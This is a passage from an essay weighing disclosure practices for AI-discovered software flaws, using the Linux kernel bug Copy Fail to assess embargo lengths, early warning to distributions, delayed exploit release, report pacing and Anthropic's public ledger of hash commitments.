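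Google's Project Zero also gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes details 30 days later. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but no technical details. This is meant to alert downstream makers that a fix is coming, which is useful for a library that rarely has serious flaws. The maintainers of a Linux distribution would learn almost nothing from such an announcement about the kernel, because flaws are found there so often.

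The Linux kernel project has gone much further since Copy Fail. Its documentation page *security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* explains that several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. The private security list is now for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. Both rules would apply to Copy Fail, because it was an urgent threat that researchers found with AI.

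Linux-distros, which Solar Designer speaks for, lets the larger distributions prepare updates under an embargo of at most 14 days. Members may share what they learn only with colleagues who need it to fix the flaw. For a kernel flaw, the finder must first tell the kernel's security team and wait for the fix. The kernel's instructions warn finders not to contact linux-distros until they fully understand what doing so will require of them and of the kernel community. Shepherd called the warning "ominous and off-putting", and Kroah-Hartman replied that this was the intention.

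The two groups used to work together. Solar Designer (2026), in *syzkaller "Reporting Linux kernel bugs" out of date*, complained that a Google guide for people who find kernel bugs still described this arrangement years after it had ended. A finder who relied on the guide could easily have assumed, as Theori did, that news of the bug would reach distributions.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

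These duties would have done little for Copy Fail even if they had applied in April. They would have begun on about 30 April, when the first reports of attacks appeared, but distributions needed a warning before then. They would also do little about a missing backport, since the maker has nothing to report until it learns of an attack. The reporting duty falls mainly on companies and doesn't cover most volunteer projects. It does give a company a reason to find out which fixes its products lack, because it would be embarrassing to explain to a regulator why a two-year-old fix was missing.

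### Warning packagers first

Solar Designer's proposal fits Copy Fail best. When the kernel team knows that a flaw will attract attention, he wants the team to notify linux-distros roughly a week before publication, and never more than 14 days before. A message on 22 April, the day Copy Fail got its CVE number, would have given the distributions exactly a week. Debian needed about a day once the exploit was public, so a week would probably have been enough for most distributions.

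There is good evidence that early notice works. In March 2026 Qualys, a security firm with more experience of coordination than most, told linux-distros about another kernel flaw. Its researchers found that the distributions reviewed and tested the patches thoroughly and had their updates ready in time. The researchers concluded that warning distributions was useful, but they found it so hard to satisfy the policies of both linux-distros and the kernel team that they decided to deal only with the kernel team in future.

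The main objection is that every extra recipient could leak the information. In the PHP case, attackers started before the public announcement, perhaps because of a leak. There is also no obviously fair way to choose the recipients. Users of a small distribution that isn't on the list would get the news at the same time as the attackers.

A leak would have mattered less for Copy Fail than for a flaw without a fix, because the fix had been public since 1 April and the warning would have added only that the flaw was serious. A leak is even less of a concern for a missing backport, since the finder normally has to tell only one packager. Other packagers may have missed the same fix, though, so the finder should check the main related packages before anyone publishes. Under its existing policy, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the necessary information before publication when a flaw affects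 many projects at once.

Early notice has little downside, and users of the distributions benefit the most from it. But Kroah-Hartman doesn't want the kernel team to send it, and many finders don't know that they need to.

### Is a public fix already a disclosure?

Another proposal is to treat a flaw as public once its fix is public. Finders and maintainers would then explain the danger when the fix appears, rather than hoping attackers overlook the fix. For Copy Fail, this would have moved the warning from 29 April to 1 April.

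A second kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, shows why people find this attractive. Schneier (2026), in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, quotes a news report from 8 May that researcher Hyunwoo Kim published the flaw after somebody broke the embargo. Kim said it gave full control of all major distributions and that none had a patch. He had followed the kernel's custom of fixing a bug openly without drawing attention to it and describing its seriousness only to a closed group. Someone else saw the fix, worked out what it meant and said so in public.

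Models can now quickly use a kernel fix to work out how to crash an unpatched kernel. Once a fix is public, an embargo on explaining the vulnerability it addresses mainly keeps that information from people who aren't studying the commits, and they are often the people who need to install the fix.

The objection to an immediate announcement is that not all attackers study the commits either. Even a well-equipped attacker has to choose which commits to examine, and an announcement would direct them to the right one. If the announcement had come on 1 April, the distributions would have had no time to prepare. The best compromise is probably to warn packagers when the fix becomes public and everybody else a week later, or immediately if the news gets out.

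The kernel's rule for AI-found bugs goes further by treating them as public even before there is a fix. It grew out of a mailing-list discussion of *Documentation*, the patch that added guidance on AI to the kernel's rules. One developer in that discussion wanted a simple rule that any security bug found by AI is public. This spares maintainers some of the overload that *Documentation* attributes to AI-assisted reviews.

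Earlier disclosure harms users, who may learn of a flaw when they can't do anything about it. ROI AI (2026), a vendor that joined the oss-security debate, called the idea absurd because it puts maintainers under more time pressure and helps attackers. Holt (2026), another participant, argued more persuasively that somebody else could use a language model to find a flaw in a small project, but that doesn't mean anyone is looking. Researchers scan large, popular projects far more often.

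That distinction seems right. The kernel's rule may be reasonable for the kernel, which many people search with the same models, but it would be bad for a library with one volunteer maintainer. For a missing backport, the rule changes nothing about the flaw, which is already public, but it would be harmful if finders took it as permission to publish lists of unpatched packages without telling the packagers.

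### How long should the embargo last?

Holt didn't expect 90 days for a small project, but thought "a few would be nice". How much a shorter embargo helps depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime. If that chance is *p* each day, the chance of at least one other discovery in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of another discovery each day | Over 7 days | Over 14 days | Over 90 days |
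|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 2% | 5% | 26% |
| 1 in 30 | 21% | 38% | 95% |

If the chance that someone else finds the flaw is one in 300 each day, a 90-day embargo usually holds. If the chance is one in 30, it almost certainly fails, and even a two-week embargo is risky. Nobody knows the true rates, which must differ greatly between the kernel and an obscure library, and the next finder may be a defender who also reports the flaw. But the table shows why one deadline for all software no longer makes much sense.

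Shorter embargoes would ease the pressure on people who coordinate many reports. Stanley wrote that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days and that their processes were "bursting at the seams". But shorter embargoes would strain maintainers who have little time, and could harm users if a rushed patch turned out to be wrong.

A shorter deadline would have made Copy Fail worse. Theori published 37 days after its report, well within the usual 90. A 14-day limit would have ended on 6 April, only five days after the fix reached the mainline, and the distributions would have been just as unaware. But for a missing backport, a deadline of a week or two after the report to the packager seems about right. Packagers rarely need a long embargo, although some ports to very old code are hard enough to justify an extension.

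### Holding back the exploit

A finder can publish a warning without a working exploit. In the Copy Fail case, Theori released both together, and reports of attacks followed within about a day. CyberScoop reported hundreds of further proofs of concept within five days, mostly copies with cosmetic changes or translations into other programming languages. Theori's release spared attackers the work of writing their own exploit, though they might soon have done so anyway.

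Anthropic's 45-day wait would have helped, though it isn't obvious when the wait should start. It would have ended on 16 May if counted from the mainline fix on 1 April, or on 14 June if counted from Debian's update on 30 April. The later start fits the purpose of the rule better, because Debian users couldn't install the fix until Debian released it.

For a missing backport, the 45-day wait before publishing an exploit should begin when the packager releases its update. If it began with the upstream fix, the wait for a flaw fixed upstream in 2024 would already be over, and the finder could publish an exploit before the packager had read the report.

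Delaying the release of a working exploit benefits users but loses the finder some publicity. It also deprives defenders of the surest way to test a patch, and they have less reason to trust a finder who provides no evidence. A harmless test that detects the flaw without giving control of the system would meet most of these needs. Finders could also send the full exploit privately to packagers.

Waiting a few weeks to publish a working exploit seems worthwhile, because it keeps the exploit from people who couldn't have built one and has only a small downside. The strongest argument against waiting is that attackers with a good model can build the exploit from the fix. Some attackers can do this for some flaws, but even the best model in Anthropic's tests failed on more than half of the patches.

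### Better reports, and fewer at once

In the oss-security debate, Holt also asked people who publish AI-found flaws to have their AI write a possible patch. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to supply one. This moves work from the maintainer to the finder, who has just been working on the flaw and usually has more computing power.

Supplying an upstream patch wouldn't have helped much in the Copy Fail case, because kernel developers wrote one in only nine days. Tested ports for the older long-term branches would have been far more useful, because those branches still had no fix when the exploit came out. Similarly, a good report of a missing backport would name the upstream fix, show that the package lacks it, and include a port and a test for the flaw.

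Patches also take work to review, and a ported fix that compiles can still leave the flaw open. A maintainer may check a plausible patch written by a stranger's model less carefully than one they had to write themselves. A test for the flaw reduces this risk, but it is also a starting point for an exploit, so the finder should send it privately.

Limiting the number of reports keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed, but it leaves users exposed for longer to flaws that the finder already knows about. Anthropic says that it won't send a project large volumes of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. Suppose a finder has 120 flaws in a project that can handle ten reports a month. The last report will go out almost a year later, and its 90-day deadline won't start until then. Meanwhile, other people with similar models can find the same flaw. Anthropic exempts flaws that attackers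 are already using, which is sensible but doesn't help if nobody has noticed the attacks.

A limit on reports would have made no difference to Copy Fail, which Theori reported once. The large volume came later, when the CVE team scored 168 flaws in a day. Distributions needed a short list of the flaws with working exploits, which is close to what Solar Designer asked for when he wrote of "a high-quality signal". A packager with many missing backports could use the same kind of list. Since the fixes already exist, sending them all in one batch, ordered by risk, makes more sense than releasing a few at a time.

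### Claims that people can check later

Coordinated disclosure makes a company's claimed findings hard to check, because the evidence has to stay secret until the flaws are fixed. Hash commitments partly solve this. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, any change to the text produces a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint. A finder can therefore publish a report's fingerprint now and the report itself later, and anyone can confirm that the two match.

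Anthropic keeps a public ledger of such fingerprints, with 7,349 entries at the start of November 2026. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, an entry contains only the fingerprint and a date. Anthropic then adds severity ratings and the date of discovery, and it reveals the project and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays in the ledger with a note, so the company can't quietly delete its mistakes.

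The dates are the weak point because they come from Anthropic's own records. The company acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint therefore proves that the report hasn't changed since the fingerprint appeared, but not that Anthropic had the report on the stated date. Outsiders could fix this by saving dated copies of the ledger, or Anthropic could post each fingerprint to a public record that it doesn't control.

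Readers also can't tell from the ledger how often the models are wrong, because it lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It leaves out the rest of the nearly 38,000 candidates that the company counts.

A commitment would have settled part of the argument over Copy Fail, in which people on oss-security spent several days trying to establish what Theori had told the kernel's security team. If Theori had published a fingerprint of its report on 23 March and the report itself on 29 April, anyone could have confirmed that Theori had described a working exploit before the fix existed. The fingerprint wouldn't have shown that the team had received or read the report, and it wouldn't have given any Linux distributions advance warning.

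When a package is missing a backported fix, a cryptographic commitment lets the finder prove they found the problem first without naming the package. This takes almost no effort, and it removes one reason to publish early because the finder can still get credit. Outsiders can also use the commitment to test the finder's honesty, but users are no safer until the packager applies the fix.
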